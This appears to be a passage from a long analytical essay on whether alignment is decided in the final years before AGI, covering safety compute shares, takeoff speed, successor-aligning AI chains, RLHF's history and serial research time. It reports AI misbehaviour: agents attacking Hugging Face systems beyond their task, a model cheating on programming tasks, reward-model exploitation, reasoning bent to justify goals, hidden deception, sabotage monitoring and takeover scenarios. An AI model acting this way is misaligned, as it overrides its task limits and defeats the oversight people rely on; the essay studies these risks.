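OpenAI has since become more explicit about its plan, but not about how much of its labour goes into alignment. Pachocki puts building an automated AI researcher, and working with it on alignment, first among the company's priorities. OpenAI hopes to have that researcher by March 2028. The company also admits that it doesn't yet know how to get safely to AI that fully improves itself, and that it can't assume safety work will keep pace. Its published breakdown of what its agents do separates tasks such as coding and analysing experiments, but doesn't separate safety research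 from capability research. In February 2026 OpenAI had said that much of its internal alignment effort went into methods meant to keep pace with capability, but this describes only how it divides its alignment work.

In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to Superalignment, a team working on how to align superintelligence. Fortune (2024) reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team never received close to that much and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The company disbanded the team in less than a year. This strongly supports Cotra's worry, because OpenAI was probably under much less pressure then than companies would be at crunch time.

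In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee it and how they divide their compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that, by the company's own figures, safety work used roughly 6% of research compute and AI-driven research about 12% during about a week that month. If a company kept safety at 6% during crunch time, 6,000 of Cotra's 100,000 researchers would work on it instead of 100. The comparison is rough because experiments and training runs also use compute. The 6% is also a measurement, not a commitment, and a company could easily cut the share once competition intensified.

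Outside funders might struggle to make up the difference. When Cotra spoke, more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money went to salaries, and she imagined that most of it might eventually pay for AI labour instead. But a company with a clear lead could keep its best systems to itself, or charge outsiders as much as the compute would be worth to it for building stronger systems. Cotra expects the leading companies to be close together when crunch time begins, which would push them to keep selling access. She is much less sure what would happen after that.

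Others have proposed numbers for the companies to adopt. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a forum post by ptd (2026), calls for companies to commit 25% of their compute to safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25% figure comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30% of a plant's capital costs. ptd calls 25% obviously too little, but thinks companies might agree to it.

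Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would limit capability research instead. In their example, its share of a company's compute falls from 66% to 20%, but serving customers then takes 51%, so the limit doesn't automatically produce much safety research. Cotra had doubted that regulators could tell capability research from safety research. Dean and Larsen propose a dividing line, along with auditing that they think could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat.

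The compute for safety research might not have to come from capability research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) built a model in which a regulator can take it from customers instead. In the main version, doing this early in takeoff lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. Cutting capability research as well lowers it by at most one more percentage point. Taking compute from customers might suit a company afraid of losing its lead, though the company would have to give up revenue. The numbers also depend on Gan's assumptions about how much safety research reduces risk.

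Gan also finds little downside to committing to a fixed share before anyone knows how well safety research will work, unless the research also makes AI more capable. Pachocki's examples suggest that safety research often does. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, advanced alignment and was also the key to making early AI assistants useful.

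### OpenAI's case for an early, slow takeoff

If time close to AGI is so valuable, it may be worth reaching that period sooner in order to spend longer in it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this kind of argument in 2023, writing that many at the company thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the reasoning, though its two authors didn't work at OpenAI and didn't fully accept the argument.

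A long wait followed by a slow takeoff would be safer still, but the authors argue that a long wait makes a slow takeoff less likely, partly because coordination might get harder. In 2023 a handful of Western companies led the field, and most of them openly acknowledged the risks of AI. A larger and more varied group would probably find it harder to agree to slow down.

The other reason is compute overhang, which is existing computing power that a new method could use at once. Suppose the compute available for training doubles every year. If companies always use all of it, they train with twice as much each year. If governments ban larger training runs for four years while factories keep making chips, the first company to train afterward can use sixteen times as much compute as before, and capability may jump. Using new compute as it arrives avoids the jump but brings AGI closer.

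A pause now adds months before takeoff but removes months during it. One commenter estimated the tradeoff by assuming that better algorithms and better hardware contribute about equally to progress. A six-month pause would stop progress on algorithms but not hardware, so it would add six months now and remove three later. The pause is worthwhile only if a later month is worth less than two present ones. If a later month is worth ten present ones, as another commenter guessed, the pause gives up the equivalent of 30 present months to gain six. Both figures are guesses, though, and an extra late month may be worth much less than the average one if the late period is already long and full of researchers.

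Others objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff. Companies can hurry towards AGI, but the speed of progress after that depends mostly on the technology. If takeoff is fast anyway, companies that hurried will have lost early years without getting a slower takeoff in return.

One reply defended hurrying with made-up odds. If takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, hurrying lowers humanity's chance of survival from 1% to zero. If overhang matters a great deal and alignment is merely tricky, hurrying raises it from 5% to 50%. If the two cases are equally likely, the average chance is 25% with hurrying and 3% without. With these numbers, hurrying is better even if the second case has only a 3% probability. But this assumes that early research is almost useless when alignment is hard. If early research could raise the chance of survival in that case to 20%, hurrying would be better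 only if the second case had a probability above about 31%.

Overhang might also be avoidable without hurrying. Another commenter pointed out that chipmaking depends on a fragile supply chain spread over several countries, so a few participants could slow it down. A pause that slowed both hardware and software would leave much less unused compute.

OpenAI assumed in its argument that overhang was lower in 2023 than it would be later, and companies have added a great deal of compute since. OpenAI says its own supply has grown significantly since 2025. As long as companies use new chips when they arrive, a larger supply needn't mean a larger overhang for existing methods. But if someone discovered a far more efficient way to train models, companies could apply it to the whole supply at once, and AI systems able to do research could also use the whole supply at once. So as companies keep buying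 compute, a new method could cause a bigger jump in capabilities.

The restrictions on Astra in August 2026 showed how easily compute can be moved. In the week after they began, the number of chips OpenAI's researchers used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the number used for other models rose enough to offset about 85% of that drop. The company could presumably move the chips back just as quickly if it lifted the restrictions, so pausing only the strongest models might still create an overhang. The same flexibility would help Cotra's plan, since a company could probably move compute into alignment research within weeks.

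Coordination has probably become harder too. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026), citing *The Economist*, reports that researchers founded 29 independent AI laboratories in two years and raised $23 billion, although fewer than 35% had released a commercial product. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity" and warned that competition could make safety harder to prioritise. The argument for hurrying still has some force because overhang and competition could get worse, but companies can no longer count on the favourable conditions it described in 2023.

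### Each system aligns the next

Cotra's plan and OpenAI's argument both rely on a chain of AI systems in which each one aligns its successor. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives a detailed version. People would have to align only the first automated researchers. Those would build a slightly stronger successor, which would build another, so no system would have to align one much more capable than itself. The last system would be very different from the first, but the ability to check systems would grow along the way because each overseer would be almost as capable as the system it checked.

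The first system would need to follow instructions reliably on machine learning research that takes a human expert about a year, but it wouldn't need to be safe with unlimited power. People could then ask it to build a system that was reliable on two-year projects, and ask that second system to build one they could also trust in fields such as diplomacy.

At each step, the weaker system needs a way to grade work that it couldn't do itself. Many copies of it could work together to grade one long project. Or it could collect forecasting questions about past events and keep the answers from its successor. Because it knows what happened, it can grade forecasts it couldn't have made.

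The chain can fail at the first link. Critics in the comments pointed out that a system may be harmless only because it is weak. One said that Anthropic's model Claude still cheated on hour-long programming tasks, even though people can check those fairly easily. Alignment research is much harder to grade. In an early experiment, human graders rewarded a simulated robot hand that only appeared to be holding a ball. An AI trained to produce alignment research that people approve of might likewise learn to produce work that only looks right.

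Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that a merely human-level AI couldn't solve alignment, and that one clever enough to solve it would be too dangerous to trust. The reply argues that a large number of competent year-long projects would be enough, so the AI wouldn't need to be cleverer than every human genius. That is plausible if researchers can divide the problem into projects of that size and check the results, but less plausible if the problem requires a long series of steps that each depend on the last.

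Errors could also build up along the chain. One commenter imagined that alignment has a 98% chance of surviving each handover. The chance that it survives all of them is then about 82% after ten handovers and just under half after 35. Smaller steps help only if the risk per step falls by a larger factor than the number of steps rises. If developers take 70 steps of half the size and the risk per step also halves, to 1%, the chance that alignment survives is still just under half. If the risk per step falls to a quarter, 0.5%, the chance rises to about 70%.

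This calculation assumes that alignment, once lost, never comes back. The reply describes a hoped-for "basin of instruction following", in which partly aligned systems build better aligned ones. If each generation passes on 90% of the error it inherits, about 12% of the original error is left after twenty handovers, but if each passes on 110%, the error grows almost sevenfold. The same chain could correct some faults and magnify others. Carelessness that shows up in tests should shrink, because each system can look for it in the next, while a blind spot that a system shares with its successor might grow without either noticing.

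New problems may also appear partway along the chain. A critic gave the example of hallucination, where a model makes up an answer when it doesn't know one. An overseer that never hallucinates is more reliable, but not much better at stopping the next system from flattering its users. The critic also compared the chain to computer security, where programmers patch old holes while new features open others. If alignment is like that, ten successful handovers are only weak evidence that the eleventh will succeed.

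Checking each generation of AI also takes time. Cotra's default is twelve months between automated AI research and superintelligence. If training and testing a generation takes two months, that allows only six handovers, so each would have to be a large step. Smaller steps would mean either slowing down or testing each system less.

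## The view that the outcome is settled earlier or bit by bit

Cotra hopes that AI labour can fit decades of safety research into a year or so. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies brain-like AI, doubts that the most important parts would fit into that time, and wants people to do them now. Others, including OpenAI, expect people to work out alignment gradually, on one deployed system after another, so they also doubt that the last few years are special.

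### What late researchers would lack

In *"Endgame safety" for AGI* (2023), Byrnes responds to people who would save resources for researchers near the end because those researchers will understand AGI better and have early versions to test. He agrees that they will know more, but says they will also be in a rush, because if they don't deploy AGI soon, someone less careful probably will. Like Ord and Cotra, he doesn't think extra workers can make up for lost calendar time.

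Byrnes thinks conceptual research is especially likely to take years, and Soares has built a simple numerical model to support this point. New ideas also have to spread. Scientists accepted evolution and plate tectonics slowly, and Byrnes suspects that some of the holdouts had to die before their fields could agree. He complains that well-known AI researchers such as Yann LeCun have kept making basic mistakes about AI risk for years after hearing good counterarguments. Slow acceptance may matter less than he suggests, since a company can adopt a method once its own leaders accept it. Visible failures can also persuade people faster than arguments, as OpenAI's response to the incidents of summer 2026 showed.

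A late effort would also struggle to find skilled people, because a company that tries to hire hundreds of alignment researchers at once will end up with people who know less and need training. Teaching people now therefore makes a later effort more productive. AI labour weakens this objection more than the others, because a company with one AI that does good research can run many copies of it. Copies help less if the plan depends on complicated tools that people still have to build, test and debug in sequence.

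Byrnes's most serious worry is that researchers may find a problem they can't fix in time. Suppose they discover a few months before AGI that their system deceives them, and they can reliably reproduce the deception. They may still not know how to stop it. They may apply a patch that only makes the system better at hiding it. Or they may realise that the whole design is wrong when it is too late for any other design to catch up.

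Byrnes accepts that some work can't be done early. For example, nobody can work out what happens if a particular line of AGI code has a bug, or if a cosmic ray flips a bit, until someone has written the code. He also expects people to learn some much larger things only while they are building AGI, and he thinks researchers should obviously plan for both early and late work. He advises people whose research depends on knowing how AGI will work to do something else until that is known, or to prepare for each possibility.

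Byrnes also criticises people who want to reach AGI sooner so that the late work can begin. He says that bringing AGI forward by some number of years is like putting every alignment researcher into hibernation for that long. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, complained in the comments that he didn't know anyone who seriously believed the argument Byrnes was attacking. A post that Byrnes had linked as an example had argued that doing capability research now would lengthen the period for effective alignment research. Hibernation wouldn't do that, so the comparison doesn't address the post's argument.

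In reply to the better argument, Byrnes doubts that anyone can predict which obstacle to AGI will be overcome last, and therefore which research would lengthen the final period. Progress in neuroscience, for example, might shorten that period or only make it start earlier. He also thinks the world already has far more computing power than AGI needs, so hurrying can no longer prevent an overhang.

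Another commenter had a different reason to want the endgame early, which was that the share of AI labour going into alignment might fall over time. When the commenter was writing, perhaps three companies had the best models, and one of them, Anthropic, was largely focused on safety, so the share might have been a third. Two years later, if five companies with less interest in safety had joined them, it might be an eighth. Both figures now look too high, given how little of its research compute Anthropic has reported spending on safety. But the share could still fall as more companies enter, and Byrnes's hibernation comparison doesn't account for that.

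### Methods from the midgame

Buck Shlegeris thought a few years of human-level AI would make a takeover much less likely, but he doesn't expect those years to produce many new alignment methods. In 2023 he divided AI's development into three periods to plan his own career. The early game had just ended, as AI became a mainstream interest. In the midgame, companies build AI that they don't expect to transform the world. In the endgame, they believe they are about to build systems that will transform the world and might take it over. He planned for four more years of midgame and three of endgame, though he expected the midgame to last longer.

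Shlegeris wouldn't count on fundamentally new ideas arriving in the endgame, unless perhaps AI did most of the research. He thought people should expect mainly to apply techniques whose ingredients already existed. Researchers at that stage would have the real advantage of being able to study frightening behaviour in the actual models. In the midgame, people have to build artificial examples of problems they expect later, so he described much of their work as practice.

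The practice could still be very valuable. Shlegeris imagined a company whose AI systems make so many decisions that people can review only 0.1% of them. He thought the company would be delighted to hire someone who had spent four years learning how to choose that 0.1%. Suppose the systems make a million decisions a day and ten of them are sabotaged. If people review 1,000 at random, they have about a 1% chance of catching any of the ten. If a good detector ranks all ten among the 10,000 most suspicious decisions, and people review 1,000 of those at random, the chance rises to about 65%.

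Shlegeris had assumed that most of his impact would come in the midgame, but after thinking about it for a few weeks he was less sure. He might do more good by becoming an expert early and using the expertise late, perhaps as the leader of a research group of AIs. Someone who looks only at when the important decisions happen would credit the endgame with all of that value, even though he would have done most of the necessary work years earlier.

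His four years would end in 2027, but the endgame may have started already. In September 2026 Pachocki wrote that AI systems would likely drive more and more of their own development over the next few years. He also said that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. That is close to Shlegeris's description of the endgame. If Shlegeris is right about what people can do at that stage, companies will have to rely mostly on the methods they have now, unless AI finds better ones.

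### Alignment one system at a time

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company used to think of AGI as a single moment. When it expected AI to jump from toy problems to changing the world, it could only practise for the jump by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need. This is why it initially held back GPT-2, an early language model. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If that is right, the way to make the next system safe is to release the current one, within limits, and learn from what happens.

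On this view, no stage has to be decisive, as long as people notice mistakes while they are small and carry the corrections forward. In 2019 Shah estimated, extremely roughly, a 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without further help from those who worry most about the long-term future. His main reason was that gradual progress would let researchers correct their systems along the way. He also expected them to fix the underlying problems instead of working around them and deploying again.

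OpenAI is less confident than that. It is wary of assuming "alignment by default" and says lessons from earlier models may not settle what happens with new training methods. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* said the company would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the risks came to outweigh the benefits. Its *AI progress and recommendations* raises the possibility that the field should slow down as AI gets closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with less and less human help. Considering a slowdown at that point implies that OpenAI thinks it could be more dangerous than earlier ones. So OpenAI's approach is gradual for most of the way but allows for a final phase that could be more dangerous.

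Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, is even more doubtful that ordinary progress will be enough. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025), he says that safety won't be solved on its own, and that an "AI scientist" won't solve it either. He would therefore reject the hope that companies will fix alignment as a by-product of building products, or that AI labour will fix it at the end.

In 2022, Shlegeris considered how much alignment work companies would do by themselves. If takeoff is fast, the danger never becomes much more obvious than it is now, so people who already worry about it have to do most of the alignment research. If takeoff is slow, weaker systems will show many of the same problems first, and companies will work on them because misbehaving products lose money. He concluded that under a slow takeoff, today's researchers should try to predict which parts of the work companies will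 leave undone, and focus on those.

### Solving problems or hiding them

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied to Shlegeris that commercial training hides problems instead of solving them. A company trains its model until customers and testers stop complaining, so it removes the faults they can see. Suppose a model has 100 faults and testers can see 80 of them. If training removes 90% of the visible faults, 8 of those remain, along with all 20 hidden ones. Testers would see a 90% improvement, but the true improvement would be 72%.

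That model is still much safer than before, so Wentworth's argument works only if training does something worse than miss the hidden faults. It might turn visible faults into hidden ones. If a quarter of the 72 faults that seemed to disappear were only hidden, the model would have 38 hidden faults, almost twice as many as it started with. People would then trust the model more, while its remaining faults would be harder to find.

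In an online exchange about Shah's views, people discussed a milder version of the worry. Researchers building image generators had long preferred one method despite its known tendency to produce too narrow a range of pictures. They tried to fix this defect but kept using the method because its results were better. Someone replied by asking whether people would really ignore extremely compelling evidence that any AI above a certain size would kill everyone. They probably wouldn't, but they wouldn't have that evidence if the problem were well hidden.

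In 2026 Pachocki described how OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face that summer. The agents kept to a rule against manipulating people, but took other actions that were outside their task and against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. Training had taught them one good behaviour without the general restraint that OpenAI wanted. This serious failure supports Wentworth's view that companies solve less than they appear to. But the failure was visible, so it doesn't show that training concealed the problems that remained.

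A second example is closer to what Wentworth feared. Pachocki says that if developers take a model that generally has "aligned" thoughts and train it hard enough on very difficult objectives, it can learn to bend those thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal. He thinks this probably happened in recent hacking incidents involving another company's model. Someone reading such a model's reasoning might see the right principles and be reassured.

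### From a paper to the standard method

The history of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became the standard method for turning language models into chatbots, is a test of both views. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a formula called a reward function scores what a system does, and the system learns to get higher scores. This works for games that already have a score. But nobody knows how to write such a formula for scrambling an egg, and a system trained on a bad formula may score well while doing something nobody wanted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) proposed learning the formula from people's judgements, and presented this partly as a step towards aligning AI with human values.

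People watched pairs of clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each lasting one or two seconds, and chose the better clip in each pair. A separate network, the reward model, learned to give clips scores that predicted those choices. The predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the first clip's score minus the second's. A lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of two points means 88%. The system trained on these scores while people kept judging new clips of its behaviour, which helped stop it from exploiting mistakes in the reward model.

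People needed only three to five seconds for each comparison, so 700 comparisons took less than an hour. The system learned most of the original tasks from feedback on under 1% of its behaviour. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, for which the researchers had no obvious formula. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Christiano recalls that most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements.

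Applying the method to chatbots took several more years. Christiano tried it on a small language model in mid-2017, but the results weren't promising enough to continue. A team led by Geoffrey Irving finished OpenAI's first full version for language models in 2019. Christiano's team improved it until it seemed ready for products, and another team began putting it into use. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, about five and a half years after the original paper. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) calls RLHF one of the earliest and most influential methods of its kind, and lists GPT-4, Claude and Gemini among the models that have benefited from it.

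### Would someone else have done it soon?

The central idea was older than the 2017 paper. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, describes an earlier system called TAMER, in which people scored an agent's actions and a reward model learned from the scores. Christiano and colleagues described their main contribution as making this kind of learning work with large neural networks and much harder tasks. Other researchers extended TAMER to neural networks a year later, which suggests that the field was close to this step anyway.

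Christiano thinks RLHF was certain to happen eventually. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Christiano published his defence, was less sure. He pointed out that before ChatGPT, no other company focused on capability had set up its own RLHF training except Anthropic, which had many of the same people. They were mainly arguing about whether the research had done harm by making AI profitable sooner, but their evidence also helps show how much difference the early work made.

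Christiano and Habryka disagreed about how good chatbots could have been without RLHF. OpenAI had trained one model, text-davinci-002, to imitate answers that people rated highly, and then used RLHF on its successor, text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen only modest differences between them, though OpenAI may also have changed the training data, so those differences may not reflect RLHF alone. Habryka pointed to Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that misbehaved badly in early 2023. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had not used RLHF on Sydney, and Habryka called it "economically unviable". But a commenter noticed that Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not, so Microsoft may have trained it badly.

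Another commenter told Christiano that his work on RLHF achieved nothing if other people would have developed it anyway, and did harm by speeding up AI if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that scientists mostly make a difference by doing things sooner and in a different way than others would have. He also thought it was good to steer companies towards a flexible method before they settled on cruder ones. This is a reasonable case for early work, but it is a much weaker claim than that early work settled the outcome. The evidence suggests that the 2017 researchers brought a useful method forward by an unknown period, perhaps a year or more.

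RLHF is also an easy case for the view that industry will do what is needed, because companies wanted their chatbots to be helpful and inoffensive. It is weak evidence about whether they will do the research that worries Byrnes most, such as finding out years in advance that a whole approach to AI is unsafe, because they have no comparable commercial reason to do it.

Christiano's main reason for finishing RLHF early was to start on harder problems. People can't easily judge an answer they don't understand, so he wanted AI systems to help them, for example by debating each other in front of a human judge. Most of this follow-up work went badly on GPT-3 and improved only with later models. Christiano had expected interesting results on models about a hundred times smaller than the ones the work turned out to need. He considers this the best argument against his work having had much impact,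 since people could have waited and meanwhile done research that suited small models.

This part of the history supports the final-phase claim. Christiano, who helped produce one of the best-known successes of early alignment research, expects the great majority of effective safety work to come when people have systems much closer to being dangerous. He still thinks it is hard to make progress on the difficult problems before anyone has implemented the basic solutions.

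He also answers the charge that RLHF covers up problems. He agrees that it removes behaviour that looks bad and can leave behaviour that looks fine but isn't. But he says researchers can still train models without it, or deliberately use weak judges and then have stronger ones check the results, which gives them realistic examples of a model fooling the people who train it. He adds that companies without RLHF would have tried many cruder fixes before looking for a deep one. This is a good answer for researchers who look for hidden faults, but a company that sees only the improved product could still be overconfident.

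### What has changed in the method

Developers have since replaced many parts of the 2017 method. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, covers several of the changes. One limits how far a language model drifts from its original behaviour while it is trained to score well on the reward model, which reduces its opportunities to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Another, direct preference optimisation, trains the model on people's choices without building a separate reward model. The book also covers three newer methods, KTO, ORPO and SimPO, that train directly on preferences.

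The biggest change is in who judges a model's actions. Pachocki says that an AI now usually does this, checking them against a written specification or "constitution". People still write the principles, but they no longer have to compare every pair of answers. OpenAI has also used AI-written criticism to help human judges notice flaws, and has used its o1 model's reasoning ability to improve that model's alignment. Christiano had hoped for this kind of AI assistance from the beginning, but it needed models that could read and criticise an answer competently.

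Developers also use a second group of methods that depend less on rewarding good behaviour. They add text that encourages aligned behaviour to a model's early training, or try to bring out an aligned character that the model has already learned from human writing. Pachocki says these methods can fail when developers later train the model hard on difficult goals. The approach that descends from RLHF works well in typical situations, but only if training included situations similar enough to those the model later meets.

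## What the claim implies about takeoff speed

The claim that the last years before AGI decide whether alignment succeeds mostly requires a slow takeoff, even though a sudden change might seem to make those years special. Late work can settle the outcome only if people have time to do it, so near-AGI systems must exist for at least months before anyone builds something uncontrollable. The view that a single step decides the outcome, by contrast, is compatible with a takeoff of any length, including one of days.

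It also matters which interval is short, because alignment work in the final phase needs time before AGI, while alignment work that uses AGI needs time between AGI and a system that people can't control.

### If the passage takes days or weeks

Suppose only two weeks separate the first AI good enough to help much with alignment from an AI that could take over. A thousand human researchers would do about 38 researcher-years of work in that time, but they couldn't train new colleagues or try a different kind of system. They would have to rely on the methods they already had to align the second AI, so earlier work would matter far more than anything they did in those two weeks. They could still refuse to build it, if they recognised the danger in time and had the authority to stop.

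Most of the hours of alignment research could come late even in an extremely fast takeoff, because AIs could do the work so quickly. Ten thousand copies of an AI researcher, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, would do about 19,000 years of work in two weeks, which is probably far more than humans have ever put into the subject. But each copy would have less than two years to think, and people would have only two weeks to check the results. Cotra puts the minimum useful window at six months to a year.

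The case for early work also assumes that researchers will have near-AGI systems only briefly before AGI arrives. If they had such systems for five years, and AGI then became superintelligence in a week, takeoff would be fast by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's measure, but most of the useful work could still happen in those five years. The resulting methods would have to work on the superintelligence without changes, because a week is too short to fix one that fails.

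### If it takes months to a few years

Late alignment work is most likely to outweigh earlier work if takeoff lasts between several months and a few years. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think research could be several times more valuable in a slow takeoff because researchers would have a clearer view of the system. They also imagine public support for this research matching or exceeding support for work on climate change.

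Progress might grow much more slowly than the amount of work. In the earlier example, researchers do 100 researcher-years of work before the final phase and 10,000 during it. If each late year is worth three early ones and progress is proportional to effort, the late work contributes 300 times as much as the early work. But if each doubling of total effort brings the same amount of progress, the gap is much smaller. Going from 1 researcher-year to 100 takes between six and seven doublings, and the late work adds only about eight more. Late work would then account for about 55% of the progress, despite making up 99% of the researcher-years. The exact share of progress depends on where the counting starts.

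Even if takeoff is the right length, most of that time might come after AGI. If systems close to AGI appear only a month before AGI, and superintelligence follows three years later, most of the useful late work will happen in those three years. Cotra's plan could still succeed, but the final-phase claim as defined here would be false, because it is about the years before AGI.

### If it takes decades

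If AI takes thirty years to go from slightly useful in research to superintelligent, people will build, study and correct many generations of systems along the way. A short period near the end would not have to be very different from the one before it. This is the kind of gradual progress in which OpenAI hopes to learn from each system it deploys.

The last few years could still contain a large share of the work simply because the field keeps growing. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community, which has long supported AI safety work, at 10 to 25% a year. If alignment work grew at those rates for thirty years, the last three years would hold between 26% and 49% of it. If it doubled every year, they would hold almost 88%. Being the busiest years wouldn't make them different in kind or mean that choices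 made in them decided the outcome.

A long takeoff could also end abruptly. AI might improve slowly for 28 years, automate AI research, and then make the remaining progress in two. That takeoff would last decades and still have a distinct last phase. Progress would have to be fairly even as well as slow to rule out such a phase.

If superintelligence comes decades after AGI, the years before AGI could still form a distinct phase. But those years would be less likely to decide the outcome, because people could keep correcting AGI in the decades that followed.

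### A decisive step without a fast takeoff

Yudkowsky used his dragon comparison to argue that one step can decide the outcome even if AI matures over a decade. In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of his and Soares's book, Clara Collier argued that their case does depend on speed. She thought the idea of a single critical try assumed that today's systems are too different from superintelligence to teach us anything about it. If progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, she expected people to have more than one try.

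*Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to Collier's review, compares superintelligence to an asteroid spotted so late that engineers have time for only one attempt to deflect it. Earlier space missions have taught the engineers a great deal, but if this attempt fails, everyone dies. The essay cites the scenario *AI 2027* as an example of continuous but fast progress. Its forecasters extended existing trends and still arrived at an AI that rapidly improves itself and takes over.

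In a comment under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier conceded that she had overstated how much the book relies on an intelligence explosion. She still thought the book's certainty of disaster required a radical discontinuity between the first AGI and earlier systems. She also doubted that there is a particular level of intelligence at which an AI becomes able to take over the world. An AI might outperform human experts across a very wide range of abilities and still fail to take over, for example because its biological plans needed slow laboratory experiments. What happened at that stage would depend on how people, and people working with other AIs, responded.

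The asteroid is a good answer to Collier's original argument, because useful experience doesn't make a fatal mistake reversible. But her later point suggests that the dangerous step could be spread over several attempts. If a misaligned system tries to take over with only a 10% chance of success, people have a 90% chance of surviving and learning from the attempt. A patient system would wait for better odds, so people get these extra chances only if some systems act too soon.

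A decisive step doesn't require a fast takeoff. But unless something important changes abruptly, it is hard to be nearly certain that people will fail at that step, because they might have learned enough from earlier systems to succeed.

### How much serial time alignment needs

Whether a few years would be enough depends partly on how much of the work people have to do in sequence. Soares's model, which he calls a toy, assumes that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 researcher-years. People can split 900 of those into separate five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four strands of research that take 25 years each, because every step depends on the one before. Assigning more than four people to these strands wouldn't finish them any sooner.

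If AGI is 26 years away in this model, bringing it two years closer is fatal, even if researchers finish all 900 years of divisible work in exchange. Soares directs this argument at people who advance AI capabilities to have better systems to study. He thinks they are using up scarce serial time to get more of the work that extra people could do anyway.

Soares expects even the divisible work to be done inefficiently. He thinks it would more realistically take 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. That comes to 900 useful researcher-years out of 18,000. A large field can absorb that much wasted effort, but it can't make up for a lack of calendar time by hiring more people.

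He puts the study of an existing AI's thoughts and behaviour mostly in the divisible part, because many people can make observations at once. He puts theory mostly in the serial part. He thinks Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry each took someone years of reworking the basic concepts. He also thinks fields often build on slightly mistaken ideas until a younger generation, trained in those ideas, sees how to replace them. If alignment needs three such rounds, he doubts that any number of people could complete them in five years, and he considers even 25 years optimistic.

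If Soares's numbers are right and only humans do the research, a three-year final phase would be too short to complete even one five-year piece unless it had started earlier. The strands would have to begin at least 22 years before the final phase. A takeoff long enough to include them would last decades and might have no distinct final phase. Under these assumptions, it is hard to find a takeoff speed at which the final-phase claim is true.

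Cotton-Barratt and Ord also see some benefit in doing work serially, but they expect the quantity of good work done in a slow takeoff to outweigh it. They add that a slower takeoff lets researchers do more of the extra work in sequence. In Soares's model, quantity can't make up for lost time because he assumes that nobody can divide the strands. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether alignment contains such strands.

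Soares's evidence that some research steps must be done in sequence comes from the history of mathematics and physics. One commenter objected that theory is unusually serial, and that engineering can speed up greatly when more people join, as it has in wartime. Another replied that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle. That reply seems right about giving a superintelligence a particular goal, but less clearly right about the more modest task of making the first AIs that do alignment research trustworthy enough to continue it.

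### What fast AI researchers would change

AI labour could change the result completely, because an AI can think faster as well as work in many copies. In the comments under MIRI's essay, someone who appears to be Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed that AI could do about 3 million AI labour-years of work per calendar year once people handed alignment over to it. His guess had each copy working at about 50 times human speed and a fifth of the labour going into alignment, and he described the uncertainty as very wide.

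On those figures, about 12,000 copies would work on alignment at once. Greenblatt estimated that they would do as much in two months as 10,000 top human experts could in about eight years, and as much in six months as those experts could in 25 years.

Neither Greenblatt nor Soares combined their numbers, but the arithmetic is simple. At 50 times human speed, a five-year piece of research takes about five weeks, and a 25-year strand takes six months. Soares's whole programme needs only 184 workers at once, 180 for the pieces and four for the strands, so Greenblatt's 12,000 copies could finish it in six months with almost all of them unused.

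The amount of labour hardly affects this. With a hundredth as much, 120 copies would work on alignment. They would need two rounds, or ten weeks, to get through the five-year pieces, and the strands would still take six months. Even if alignment got only 0.1% of the original labour instead of 20%, 60 copies could finish in about six months. The amount of labour would matter if the AIs wasted as much effort as Soares expects people to. The 60 copies would then need more than six years, though the full 12,000 would still finish in six months.

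The copies' speed matters more. At only ten times human speed, a strand would take two and a half years instead of six months. But the result depends most on how much of each strand is spent waiting for things that faster thinking can't speed up, such as experiments or human decisions. The table shows how long one 25-year strand would take under different assumptions.

| Share of the strand that AI can't speed up | At 10 times human speed | At 50 times | At 250 times |
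|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 years | 6 months | 5 weeks |
| 2% | 3 years | 1 year | 7 months |
| 10% | 4.8 years | 3 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 13.8 years | 12.8 years | 12.6 years |
| All of it | 25 years | 25 years | 25 years |

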